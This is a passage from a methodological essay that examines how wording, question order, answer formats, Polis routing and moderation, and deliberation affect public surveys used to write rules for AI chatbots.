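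The three equivalent pairs are a better test.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm scores | Judgments more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Defeating a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across all three pairs, 16.7% of 281 judgments differed by more than 30 points. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and two of those decisions are debatable. The requests about bank executives are for different facts, and Ghafouri and colleagues treated them as equivalent because both are harmless. One of the app requests rules out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. Someone who thinks the stated intention matters could reasonably score them differently. The reactor requests are the closest to being the same request in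 different words, and they are the only pair whose average score clearly changed.

Individual judgments can be unstable even when their average barely changes. For the app requests, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points, but they did so in both directions, and the average changed by about 1 point. For the reactor requests, more raters changed their scores in the same direction, and the average fell by 15 points. An organizer who labeled a request harmful when its average score exceeded 50 would still have given both versions of each request the same label.

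The 16.7% also has no baseline. Nobody rated the same request twice, so some of these differences might have appeared even with identical wording. The repeated ratings in PRISM can't provide a baseline, because the 44 pairs include only inconsistent ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small follow-up survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded requests. About 13%, or two people, changed a score by 15 points or more. With so few participants, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The results are also hard to reconcile. Across the two pairs, the average score shifted by a mean of 17.7 points, with a standard deviation of 11.5, which implies a shift of about 26 points for one pair. If only two people had moved by 15 points or more, that pair's average could have shifted by about 25 points at most, even if those two had crossed the entire scale and everyone else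 had moved 14 points.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The result most relevant to rules comes from PluriHarms, where removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of the requests. That figure measures the effect of changing the raters rather than the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues split raters at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority label, using 50 as the cutoff for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 labels compared with drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11.

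PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 flips would be 11%. Adding the 11 flips from the other half gives 28, or 18.7%, which suggests that the published figure combines the two. If so, removing inconsistent raters flipped about one label in nine rather than almost one in five. Some of these flips could also have come from using fewer raters. Repeatedly removing a random half of the raters would show how many flips to expect by chance.

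The consistent half also judged requests more harshly, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments, but the way they measured consistency may have contributed to this result. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores within a theme vary as much as scores chosen at random, which they take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

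Suppose a theme contains five requests, from mild to severe. A strict rater scores them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, with a variance of 14. A second rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with a variance of 800. If random sets of either person's scores also have a variance of 800, the strict rater's ratio is 0.02 and the second rater's is 1. The second rater's scores follow the order of severity perfectly, but by this measure they are little better than random.

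Filtering on this ratio can therefore select people who consider everything in a theme harmful. In a public input process, this could make a rule on medication doses stricter just by removing participants who distinguish ordinary questions from dangerous ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores were more orderly than chance. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the differences between raters. The ratio varied over four times as much between themes as between raters, so organizers may learn more by looking for unstable themes than for unreliable raters.

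### The order of topics in a survey on AI regulation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide better evidence on order effects because they randomized the order of topics. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of proposals with randomly varied features to measure how much each feature affects their choice.

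Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Respondents compared three pairs of proposals each for AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Before each topic, they read a short text on the benefits and risks.

On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They preferred governments to technology firms by only about 3 points, and international rules to national ones by a similar margin. The preference for governments was 4.0 points stronger in the second block of questions than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger in the third block, but did not change significantly in the second. The preference for safety did not change significantly in either block.

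These changes are small, but two of the preferences were small too. Combining the average leads with the changes between blocks gives a rough estimate for each position, assuming all three count equally.

| Preference | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 12 points | 11 points | 13 points |
| Governments over technology firms | 1 point | 5 points | 4 points |
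| International over national rules | 2 points | 2 points | 5 points |

The results of a survey that stopped after one topic might have suggested that people hardly cared whether governments or companies wrote the rules. After two more topics, the results would have shown a modest preference for governments. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the change, because tired people who choose at random weaken a preference. People may have become better at comparing the proposals, which would make their later answers better considered. Or the texts they had just read about risks may have made government oversight seem more important, in which case the later answers partly reflect those texts.

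Topic order hardly affected the preference for safety. The wording might still have affected it, since the labels were the same in every block. "People's safety against AI harms" mentions people and harms, while "technological innovation in AI" mentions neither. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to offset this by describing concrete benefits and risks beforehand. Randomly varying the labels would have tested whether the descriptions worked.

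A proposal's position on the screen had a much larger effect than topic order. Respondents chose the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, giving it a lead of almost 12 points over the other. Being listed first increased support for a proposal about as much as promising safety did. This did not bias the main results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions. If an organizer always listed the company's existing rule first, however, the results could be biased in that rule's favor.

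Some results also depended on the analysis. In China, the preference for safety was statistically significant in the unweighted responses, but not when Lundgren and Tallberg weighted the same responses to match the population.

### When equal treatment becomes an option

Answer options can also exclude what people want. A well-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that made visitors choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable driverless car crash, such as the death of an older or a younger pedestrian. Results published in *Nature* in 2018 showed that visitors preferred to spare the young over the old and people of higher social status over those of lower status. According to Tahaei and colleagues, the project covered 40 million decisions and 233 countries, but most responses came from North America, Europe and parts of South America.

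In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in the same journal that the format had created much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. When they let people say that the car should treat both sides equally, most chose that option for gender, age and status.

Both results can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose 70% of people want a car to ignore age, 20% want it to spare the young, and 10% want it to spare the old. If everyone has to choose between young and old, and four-fifths of the first group choose the young, then 76% of all respondents will choose to spare the young. An engineer could read the 76% as strong support for a rule that only 20% of people want.

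Someone deciding whether to write a rule first needs to know whether people want the AI to make the distinction at all. A forced choice shows only which way people lean. An option for equal treatment lets them reject the distinction, although some may choose it because it sounds decent or spares them a difficult decision. Ranking chatbot replies without allowing ties has a similar weakness to a forced choice. A person who finds two replies equally good has to put one above the other, and an analyst may mistake this for a preference.

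### What people picture when they read "AI"

Rules for chatbots often refer simply to "the AI", which may bring different things to mind. For *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed US adults twice in 2023. They asked whether people agreed with statements about "sentient" AIs in one survey and about all AIs in the other. On one statement, agreement was 15.7 points higher for sentient AIs.

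The two samples answered different questionnaires at slightly different times, so this was not a split-ballot experiment. Adding "sentient" also changes the question, since someone can sensibly think that only an AI with feelings deserves moral concern. Still, the result shows how much people's answers can depend on the kind of system they have in mind.

People also rated current AIs higher than large language models, the technology behind chatbots. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave current AIs an average of 67 for thinking analytically and 54 for being rational, compared with 58 and 48 for large language models. The survey's definition of AI included robots and virtual copies of human brains, so respondents may have pictured something more capable than a chatbot. An organizer could get different levels of support for "the AI should give medical advice" and "the chatbot should give medical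 advice", even if both words refer to the same product.

Anthis and colleagues also asked whether any existing AI was sentient. In 2023, 19% said yes, 42% said no and 39% said they were not sure. If the survey had required a yes or no and the unsure group had split evenly, the "yes" share would have roughly doubled to 38.5%. Few rules depend on this question, but the responses show how many people may lack an answer when a question about AI is unfamiliar.

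Total support can still be steady over time. Agreement with individual statements about moral concern for AIs did not change significantly between late 2021 and spring 2023, even though ChatGPT was released during that time. The share of respondents who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 51% to 59% over the same period. Each survey used new participants, so these figures do not measure whether individuals changed their minds.

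Questions about distant risks may be less reliable. In 2023, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 57% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. If both percentages are shares of everyone surveyed, at least 5% agreed with both statements. Some of this overlap may be acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a survey statement whatever it says, although both statements could be true because people could misuse an AI that they control.

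### What people write when nobody offers options

Before rating any replies, PRISM participants described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of participants, and no other value reached 25%.

People who asked for truth wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, some wanted it to present every side and let them decide, and some wanted facts that were unpopular or that they thought other people were censoring. Nearly all of them might agree with the statement "the AI should be truthful", but they could disagree about what it should say when most experts support one view and a minority disputes it. Votes on the broad statement could be stable without settling that question.

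Other requests conflicted. About 15% of participants mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed views. About 11% of participants mentioned safety restrictions, of whom 65% were in favor and 23% were against. Some of those with mixed views described practical problems, such as an AI flagging their own fiction as harmful.

Many answers included conditions. People wrote that an AI should avoid abusive language unless a user asked for it, or that it should behave differently with children. People can't express such a condition by agreeing or disagreeing with a short statement unless the statement includes it. Someone who wants a chatbot to sound human only on request could reasonably vote either way on "the AI should sound human", so a small change in emphasis might reverse the vote.

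Open questions can also influence people's answers. The PRISM question suggested that participants might want different behavior for professional help and storytelling, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often made that distinction. They also warn that participants who left something out did not necessarily oppose it. People wrote about 40 words on average and may not have mentioned things they took for granted. The 49% who asked for truthfulness are therefore the people who thought to mention it, and support would probably be much higher if participants were asked about it directly.

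Turning open answers into numbers adds another source of variation. One researcher sorted all the answers into categories, and a second independently sorted a tenth of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another researcher could therefore get noticeably different totals from the same answers, especially for vague categories such as helpfulness.

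Stated wishes can also conflict with ratings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant preferred the reply with the most mistakes. The participants probably did not notice the errors, so their choices don't show that they cared little about accuracy. But an organizer who inferred rules only from ratings might underestimate how much people value it.

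An open question could help an organizer judge which votes to trust. Converse found that people who raised a subject unprompted gave steadier answers about politics. If the same is true of AI, votes should depend less on wording among people who had already mentioned human-like behavior than among the 85% who had not. An organizer could test this by asking the open question first and then giving both groups different wordings of the same rule.

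Authentic answers to open-ended questions have become harder to collect. In 2023, Tahaei and colleagues surveyed 300 people in six countries about the benefits and risks of AI, and discarded 12 responses that they judged to be AI-generated or copied from the internet. They had planned to ask for a "story" about AI, but learned while preparing the survey that in Japan the word could suggest either real events or gossip.

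Most of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed reported no testing of their materials, so a problem like this could have gone unnoticed. Only one reported several rounds of the same survey. Nine included materials such as the questionnaire or interview guide, so outside researchers could not easily repeat many of the other surveys with different wording.

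## What the records of 119 Polis consultations show

Few surveys about AI release enough data for outsiders to reanalyze them. Polis, the platform used for the 2023 public constitution, is an exception because organizers who publish a report also make every statement and vote available for download. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) collected these files from 271 consultations and analyzed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear period of activity. They contain about 6.5 million votes on 43,542 statements.

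This evidence is about the platform and comes mostly from politics and public policy, not from writing rules for AI. The sample includes consultations from Austria, Slovakia, Kenya and Japan, and one by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen that supplied almost a third of the votes. The median consultation had 332 participants and 128 statements. The records show how much of a result depends on choices around the votes, whether built into the software or made by the organizer. They can't show how people would have answered a differently worded statement, because nobody randomly assigned participants to different wordings or settings.

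### Which statement a participant sees next

Polis shows participants one statement at a time, and they can't choose which. In the 64 consultations that Gelauff calls open-ended, the median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements, so the order in which statements appeared largely determined who voted on which ones. In another 48, which had fewer statements, the median participant voted on 93% of the statements, and the order mattered less.

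Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes the choice of what to show each person as an unsolved problem, partly because nobody has defined what the best choice would be. Polis uses a weighted lottery. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, the weights favor statements that are new, that help to locate people among the opinion groups, that seem likely to build consensus, or that few people pass on. The formula is

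priority = [*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]².

*S* is the number of votes a statement has received, including passes. *a* and *p* are the estimated shares of "agree" votes and passes, with 1 added to each count and 2 to the total, as in GAC. *E*, the statement's "extremity", is higher if it separates the opinion groups. The last term is a bonus for new statements, which starts at 9 and falls to 3 after ten votes and 2 after fifteen. A statement's chance of coming next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements the participant could still see.

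The formula raises a statement's priority when participants agree with it and lowers the priority when they disagree. The table compares statements that each have ten votes and the same extremity.

| First ten votes | Priority, if unanimous rejection = 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 agree | 121 |
| 8 agree, 2 disagree | 81 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 36 |
| 2 agree, 8 disagree | 9 |
| 10 disagree | 1 |
| 10 pass | 1/121 |

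If a participant had only the first and fifth of these statements left, Polis would show the popular one next 99% of the time. The ratio between the priority of a unanimously accepted statement and that of a unanimously rejected one grows from 121 after ten votes to 961 after thirty. Extremity can partly offset a lack of agreement. After ten votes, an evenly split statement with an extremity of 0.83 would have the same priority as a unanimously accepted one with an extremity of zero.

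Passing has the strongest effect. Polis's maintainers take passes as a sign of unclear or irrelevant wording, but say they are still discussing whether people also pass on expert statements because of the technical language. A difficult word in a rule could therefore lower its GAC score and reduce its chances of collecting more votes, because passes do both.

Early votes matter for the same reason. If the first three people to see the dose rule happen to disagree with it, its priority will be one-sixteenth of what it would have been if they had agreed. It will then collect votes slowly, so those first three will make up a larger share of the final count. Small and colleagues, who developed Polis, call the formula "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic" and acknowledge that results depend on when people take part.

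The lottery can also produce an ordinary question-order effect. Organizers may add statements about the participants, such as "I have young children", and Polis gives these a fixed priority of 49, compared with about 5 for a new statement with no extremity. So participants usually describe themselves before they see most of the rules, and someone who has just thought about their children may judge a rule on medical advice differently.

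Polis gave every statement the same priority until it introduced these weights in January 2018, and a software error made the priorities equal again from March 2025 to July 2026. If the weights raise agreement, consultations that ran during the error should show less of it.

Gelauff suggests comparing consultations that ran the faulty code with those that did not, but has not done so because someone would first have to establish which ones ran it. Organizers can host their own copies of Polis, and some copies may not have contained the error. The Slovak organization DEMDIS, which ran 22 of the 119 consultations, uses a detached copy. If that copy did not contain the error, its consultations could serve as a comparison group, since the error could not explain any change that also appeared there in 2025. Differences in topics and participants would still make the result less certain than that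 of a randomized test.

### Authors' automatic votes

When someone submits a statement, Polis automatically records an "agree" vote from them. The author can't change this default, but organizers can avoid it. *Seed Comments*, an older page of Polis' documentation, describes a form that lets organizers add statements without voting on them.

Most people presumably agree with what they write, but some may submit a view they don't hold to see how others react. To estimate how many, Gelauff predicted each participant's opinion of their own statement from their earlier votes. If a participant had mostly agreed with statements whose supporters tended to reject the new one, the method would predict that the participant disagreed with it too. It produced a usable score for about half of the participant statements (6,980 of 14,105) and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of those (1,289).

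That figure is an estimate of probable disagreements, and I suspect it is too high. Polis invites people to write a statement when their own view is missing, so authors may well hold an opinion that is unusual among people who otherwise vote as they do. The method would count some of them as opposing their own statements. Applying it to statements that people actually voted for would show how often it wrongly predicts disagreement. Gelauff did compare authors' statements with the next ones they voted on, and predicted support was only slightly higher for their own (by 0.078, with a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.107).

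Even if the 18.5% figure is right, the effect on most scores is small. For a statement with 70 votes in each of two groups and about 85% agreement, changing the author's vote to "disagree" would lower GAC by about 0.012. That could matter for a statement at a cutoff, but the automatic vote is a bigger problem when a statement has few other votes.

### Which wordings reach a vote

Organizers can require approval before a statement appears, or let it appear at once and remove it later. Across 112 consultations, they approved 38% of the 37,366 statements participants submitted, rejected 45% and left the rest undecided. Participants do not learn what happened to their statements.

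The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* recommends rejecting duplicates. In its example, an organizer who has accepted "We need better traffic management" should reject "Traffic management has been really bad". But someone could think that traffic management has been adequate and still want it to improve. Although *Moderation* makes an exception for subtle differences in meaning, its example shows how easily a moderator can treat two wordings as interchangeable when voters might not.

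It also recommends splitting statements that contain more than one idea, because nobody can tell which part people agreed with. The organizers of the 2023 process did the reverse after the vote by merging similar statements into longer principles.

Accepting every variation can also leave fewer votes for each statement. Gelauff found that consultations with 10% more statements had only about 2% more votes per participant. If that relationship held for a larger increase, doubling the number of statements would raise votes per participant by about 14% and reduce votes per statement by roughly 43%.

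Organizers can't edit a submitted statement. To fix its wording, they have to reject it and enter a new version, which starts with no votes. Organizers appear to have sometimes done this. Of the statements they added after voting had begun, 9.8% closely resembled a participant's earlier statement, compared with 0.2% that resembled a later one.

Some of these pairs could provide evidence on wording, because both versions may have received votes in the same consultation. But Gelauff can't confirm that any particular pair is a replacement, and different people may have voted on each version. Organizers also reword statements they think are faulty, so the pairs would be better evidence about fixing bad wording than about choosing between two good versions.

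### Why most statements win agreement

Of the 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. This count excludes the automatic votes, so they can't explain the result.

Participants' statements were better received than the organizers' opening seed statements. Among statements with at least seven votes from others, 84.2% of approved participant statements won majority agreement, compared with 70.1% of seeds. "Disagree" made up 29.4% of the votes on seeds and 17.0% of those on participants' statements.

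Acquiescence must account for some of the overall agreement, but probably not most of it. The survey experiments described earlier found gaps of roughly 5 to 15 points between opposite versions of a statement. If 15% of participants agree with anything, a statement can win a majority with the support of only 41% of the others, and if 5% do, it needs 47%. Acquiescence would therefore give a majority to statements that were already close to an even split, and those would have to be very common to account for a figure like 81.7%. It explains the gap between seeds and participants' statements even less well, since it should raise support for both.

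People took about 10% longer to vote against the majority than with it, after Gelauff adjusted for how long and controversial the statements were. The majority usually votes "agree", so the difference may mean that some people press "agree" without much thought. But it could also arise because most statements are easy to accept and people pause over the few they reject.

Routing affects the 81.7% figure less than its formula might suggest, because the figure counts each statement once. Giving popular statements more votes raises the share of "agree" among all votes, but it doesn't give those statements more weight in this figure. Routing could still raise the figure by leaving unpopular statements with too few votes to qualify. If this effect were large, lowering the threshold should reduce the figure sharply. The figure is 83.6% with a threshold of fifty votes and 80.2% with a threshold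 of one, so the effect seems small. Changing the threshold can't rule out subtler effects, such as people becoming more agreeable after a run of popular statements, but the comparison with the 2025–2026 error would help to test for those.

Selection is a stronger explanation. People who want support for an idea have reason to phrase it so that others can accept it, and moderators then remove many of the statements that draw less agreement. Gelauff examined 1,212 statements that organizers rejected after at least ten other people had voted on them. These had drawn 9.3 percentage points less agreement than similar statements in the same consultations, mostly because more people passed on them. The increase in disagreement was not statistically significant. Moderation therefore seems to raise average agreement mainly by removing statements that left people unsure. This effect does not explain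 why the seeds drew so many more "disagree" votes than participants' statements.

A likelier reason is that organizers write some seeds to provoke disagreement. *Seed Comments* recommends submitting statements on both sides of an issue, and two opposite statements can't both win a majority unless some people agree with both. If about two in five seeds belonged to such pairs, and one statement in each pair won, this alone would lower the seeds' success rate from 84% to 70%. Nobody has counted the pairs, so this shows only that they could explain the drop. Counting them would also let researchers measure acquiescence directly.

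A majority agreed with 81.6% of the statements that organizers added later, close to the figure for participants' statements. But a single consultation supplied half of the organizers' later statements, and the average is 75.6% when every consultation counts equally. Organizers may learn from earlier votes what people will accept, but these figures are too uncertain to show that they do.

Some of the agreement is surely real, though it may depend on how broadly a statement describes the issue. Small and colleagues discuss a Taiwanese consultation on whether Uber should be allowed to operate. Uber's opponents tended to disagree that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. The two sides disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, yet both wanted fair regulation. These votes don't contradict one another, but the organizers would have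 found consensus or conflict on the same subject depending on which statements people submitted.

Broad statements are not necessarily vague. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no link between vagueness and cross-group support on Polis. It also examined statements that an AI system had drafted for small British discussion groups. Vaguer statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" or neutral ones, while opposition barely changed. Polis has a single "agree" button, so it would miss much of this drop in enthusiasm. The paper measured vagueness with simulated raters, whose results matched people's only moderately in the one test that compared them (a correlation of 0.48).

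### How Polis forms opinion groups

Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass", and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It generally leaves out people with fewer than seven votes. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns of difference between them.

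People who voted on few statements would end up near the middle of the map because their rows are mostly averages. To correct this, Polis multiplies their distance from the center by the square root of *C*/*Cₚ*, where *C* is the number of statements and *Cₚ* is the number the person voted on. Someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements would end up 2.7 times as far from the center. In the Uber consultation, the map's two dimensions captured only about 28% of the variation in votes.

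Finally, Polis groups people who are near each other on the map. It tries two to five groups and chooses the number that separates them most clearly. To keep the display from changing constantly, it adopts a new number only after that number has come out best four times in a row.

The software repeats these steps as votes arrive, starting each time from its previous result. This saves computing time, but the final groups can depend on the order in which people voted. Gelauff regrouped the participants in 112 consultations using only the final votes. The number of groups changed in 42 of them, rising in 33 and falling in 9. The number of consultations with five groups rose from 3 to 12. Changing the random starting point rarely made a difference, so chance in the algorithm is not the main cause of the changes. Gelauff does not argue that the new numbers are more accurate.

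A rule needs more agreement to reach a fixed GAC cutoff when there are more groups. In a process that selects rules by GAC, this creates an order effect that no participant would notice.

Polis also never produces a single group, so it would divide participants in two even if they broadly agreed and differed only in minor ways. About three-quarters of the consultations reported exactly two groups, but that result alone is not evidence that the participants really formed two camps.

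### What carries over to the 2023 constitution

Huang and colleagues used Polis's standard grouping method. Anthropic reported high consensus on most statements and two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. The groups may reflect a real division, but the method would have reported at least two in any case.

The routing formula probably applied as well. The process ran while Polis was using unequal priorities, and the only platform change Huang and colleagues describe is requiring people to vote before they could write. Participants could finish after 40 votes, and on average they voted on about 14% of the statements, much as in Gelauff's open-ended consultations. The software therefore selected most of what each person read before proposing a rule. It would also have directed extra votes to popular statements, so the earlier estimate of sampling error, which was based on equal numbers of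 votes per statement, is slightly too high for statements near the cutoff.

The 2023 consultation differed mostly in who took part and what they could vote on. A survey company recruited its participants, while Polis organizers often invite people through a public link. Moderators also accepted only about a quarter of the submitted statements, compared with 38% in Gelauff's records, so they had more influence over the wording.

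The formula gives some support to the organizers' view that few later participants saw the seeds. A new statement with no votes is between five and six times as likely to appear next as a seed with 27 "agree" votes out of thirty, if both have an extremity of zero. A steady supply of new statements would have made even popular seeds less likely to appear. The released votes would show how many people voted on each seed.

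## Whether deliberation makes results less sensitive to framing

Participants in the 2023 process could not discuss the statements they voted on. Advocates of deliberation see this lack of discussion as a weakness of ordinary surveys. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) argue in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* that conventional polls tend to record top-of-the-head opinions, while a deliberative poll estimates what people would think if they knew more and thought harder. If wording matters mainly because people answer with the first thing that comes to mind, a weekend of reading and discussion should reduce the effect of wording.

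Most of the evidence on whether deliberation reduces framing effects comes from politics. Companies have sponsored deliberative polls on how AI should behave, but the published results do not compare different framings.

### What deliberation would have to change

Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers suggests that discussion might make answers less sensitive to wording by bringing more considerations to mind. Suppose a person's answer is the average of the considerations they have in mind, and the wording of the question adds one. The wording supplies a third of the answer if they already had two others in mind, but only a tenth if they had nine. But discussion helps only if the other considerations don't also come from the organizer. If most of them come from a briefing with the same slant as the question, the organizer has more influence after the discussion than before it.

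Testing whether deliberation makes results less sensitive to framing requires at least two framings. In the invented example from the opening section, support for answering dose questions was 70% under one framing and 55% under the other. If support after discussion were 62% and 60%, the gap would have shrunk from 15 points to 2. Most deliberative polls use a single framing, so they would show only that support fell from 70% to 62%. They would not show whether support under the other framing ended at 60%, which would have narrowed the gap, or at 45%, which would have widened it.

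### Talking with people who have read something different

In a 2003 study, the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson varied the framing of a proposal to reform campaign finance in the United States. Participants read an article that presented the proposal either as a matter of free speech or as a way to limit the influence of special interests. Some participants gave their opinion without talking to anyone. Others first discussed the proposal in small groups, and the researchers controlled whether everyone in a group had read the same version.

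Among people who had not discussed the article, opinions depended on which version they had read. This framing effect persisted when people talked with others who had read the same version, but disappeared when groups included readers of different versions. When the researchers asked again about ten days later, the effect had faded. An organizer who collects votes straight after a briefing may therefore be measuring the briefing's influence when it is strongest.

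The result for mixed groups is encouraging, but closing the gap between framings doesn't show that a group has reached the right answer. Suppose 60% of people support the dose rule after reading about patients without a doctor, and 40% do after reading about overdoses. If mixed conversation brings support to 50% among both sets of readers, the framing effect is gone. With three overdose readers to every patient reader, support might instead settle at 45% in both sets, which also leaves no gap. Whoever decides which perspectives to include, and in what proportion, can still affect the result.

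Random assignment in a deliberative poll brings together people with different backgrounds, as in the mixed conversations, but they have all read the same briefing, as in the unmixed ones. Participants can draw on years of news and personal experience that the organizer did not choose if the subject is familiar, but if it is unfamiliar, much of what they tell each other may come from the briefing.

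### Two issues in random order

Farrar and colleagues report an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that measured how much of a deliberative poll's effect comes from discussion. In March 2002, 133 people from the area spent a weekend considering whether to expand passenger flights at the regional airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. The organizers randomly assigned participants to 16 small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse.

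Everyone answered the same questions when recruited by telephone, after the first session, and at the end of the weekend. By the second survey, both halves had received the invitation and the briefing, and had had several weeks to talk to friends and family. They differed only in which issue they had discussed on site, so any difference between them on that issue must come from the discussion session or from chance. Participants also questioned a panel of experts during the session, so the design does not distinguish between what they learned from each other and what they learned from the panel.

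Farrar and colleagues measured opinions on scales from −1 to 1. Positive numbers in the table mean that opinion moved away from local control and toward voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing or, on the airport issue, away from expansion.

| Change in average opinion | Groups that discussed this issue first | Groups that discussed it second |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, up to the second survey | 0.313 | −0.012 |
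| Revenue sharing, after the second survey | 0.090 | 0.318 |
| Airport, up to the second survey | 0.168 | 0.085 |

On revenue sharing, people's views changed when they discussed the issue and hardly at all before. On the airport, the views of both halves changed somewhat before the second survey, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Neither half changed much afterward. Farrar and colleagues attribute most of the airport shift to reading and conversation at home. The first survey was by telephone and the second on paper, which could also have shifted both halves. The change of format would not explain the large difference on revenue sharing, because it was the same for everyone.

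The table also gives a rough measure of an order effect. After one session, the changes in the two halves differed by 0.325. Over the whole weekend, the total change was about 0.40 for those who discussed revenue sharing first and 0.31 for those who discussed it second. That difference is about 0.10, so giving everyone time on both issues removed most of the gap. The sample as a whole initially preferred local control to voluntary or encouraged sharing, but had reversed that preference by the end. If the event had stopped at lunchtime on Saturday, the two halves might have recommended different policies.

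### Why the less familiar issue moved more

The most likely explanation for the difference between the issues is that people had already thought about the airport. In the year before the event, the area's main newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. At the first interview, participants correctly answered 39% of the factual questions about the airport and 25% of those about revenue sharing. By the end, they correctly answered 54% of the airport questions and 60% of the revenue sharing questions. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the experiment, notes that other deliberative polls have also produced larger changes on less prominent issues.

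The explanation is plausible, but comparing two issues cannot confirm it. The experiment randomized the order of the issues but not their familiarity. Revenue sharing also had four options, while the airport had three, and it may have been harder to understand. Each issue had only two factual questions specific to it.

If it is right, deliberation should matter more for many questions about AI than for long-running political disputes. People have heard arguments about taxes and immigration all their lives, but few have heard a debate on whether a chatbot should use emotional cues to steer a conversation. A large change after discussion could then mean either that participants worked out what they really think or that the briefing swayed them unusually easily. The New Haven results can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone received the same briefing.

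Discussion did make the results less dependent on a different choice, the order in which pairs of options are put to a vote. Suppose a third of participants rank the possible dose rules as answer, warn, refuse; a third as warn, refuse, answer; and a third as refuse, answer, warn. Two-thirds then prefer answering to warning, two-thirds prefer warning to refusing, and two-thirds prefer refusing to answering, so the winner depends on which pair is voted on last.

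Such a cycle is impossible if preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options form a line on which everybody has a favorite and likes the others less the farther they are from it. The third group breaks this pattern because its members prefer both extremes to the middle. In New Haven, the largest share of participants whose rankings fit any one line rose from 52% to 80% on revenue sharing, and from 77% to 81% on the airport. Most of the increase on revenue sharing occurred in whichever half of the sample was discussing the subject at the time. But participants can also learn a shared line from the briefing, for example if the materials present warning as the compromise between answering and refusing.

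### What a control group adds

Everyone in the New Haven experiment attended the event, so the results could not show whether the airport would have lost support anyway. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, had a control group. In 2009, organizers brought 348 people from across the European Union to a site near Brussels for three days of discussion on immigration and climate change. Sanders compared them with 729 people who did not attend but answered surveys in April and August. European Parliament elections took place between those surveys and could have changed opinions regardless of the event.

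The participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate and more favorable to the EU, and the control group did not change in the same way. This is good evidence that something about the event changed opinions, although the two groups may still have differed in ways the surveys did not measure. The organizers had invited 600 people, and those who accept such an invitation may be more willing to change their minds. Sanders could adjust only for measured characteristics, which did not include this willingness.

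The shift toward the EU is the most interesting result because the EU was not one of the two topics. Sanders tested five explanations: who chose to attend, gains in knowledge, the quality of the discussions, pressure to conform in small groups, and the influence of others at the event, such as experts and politicians. None was satisfactory. The setting might also explain the shift. Europeans from every member state met near Brussels, at an event with EU funding, to discuss what Europe should do about two shared problems, and this could have made the EU seem a natural source of solutions whatever anyone said about it. This is speculation, and the design could not test it because nobody attended a version with a different setting.

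A control group separates the effect of the whole event from changes that would have happened without it, but it does not show whether a second event with an equally fair briefing would have moved people in the same direction.

### Whether small groups distort opinions

Critics of deliberation worry that group discussion produces its own errors, as participants conform, egg each other on or defer to confident speakers. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for these patterns in 21 deliberative polls. They used 2,601 cases, each consisting of one small group's opinions on one issue before and after discussion. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the extremes, they measured

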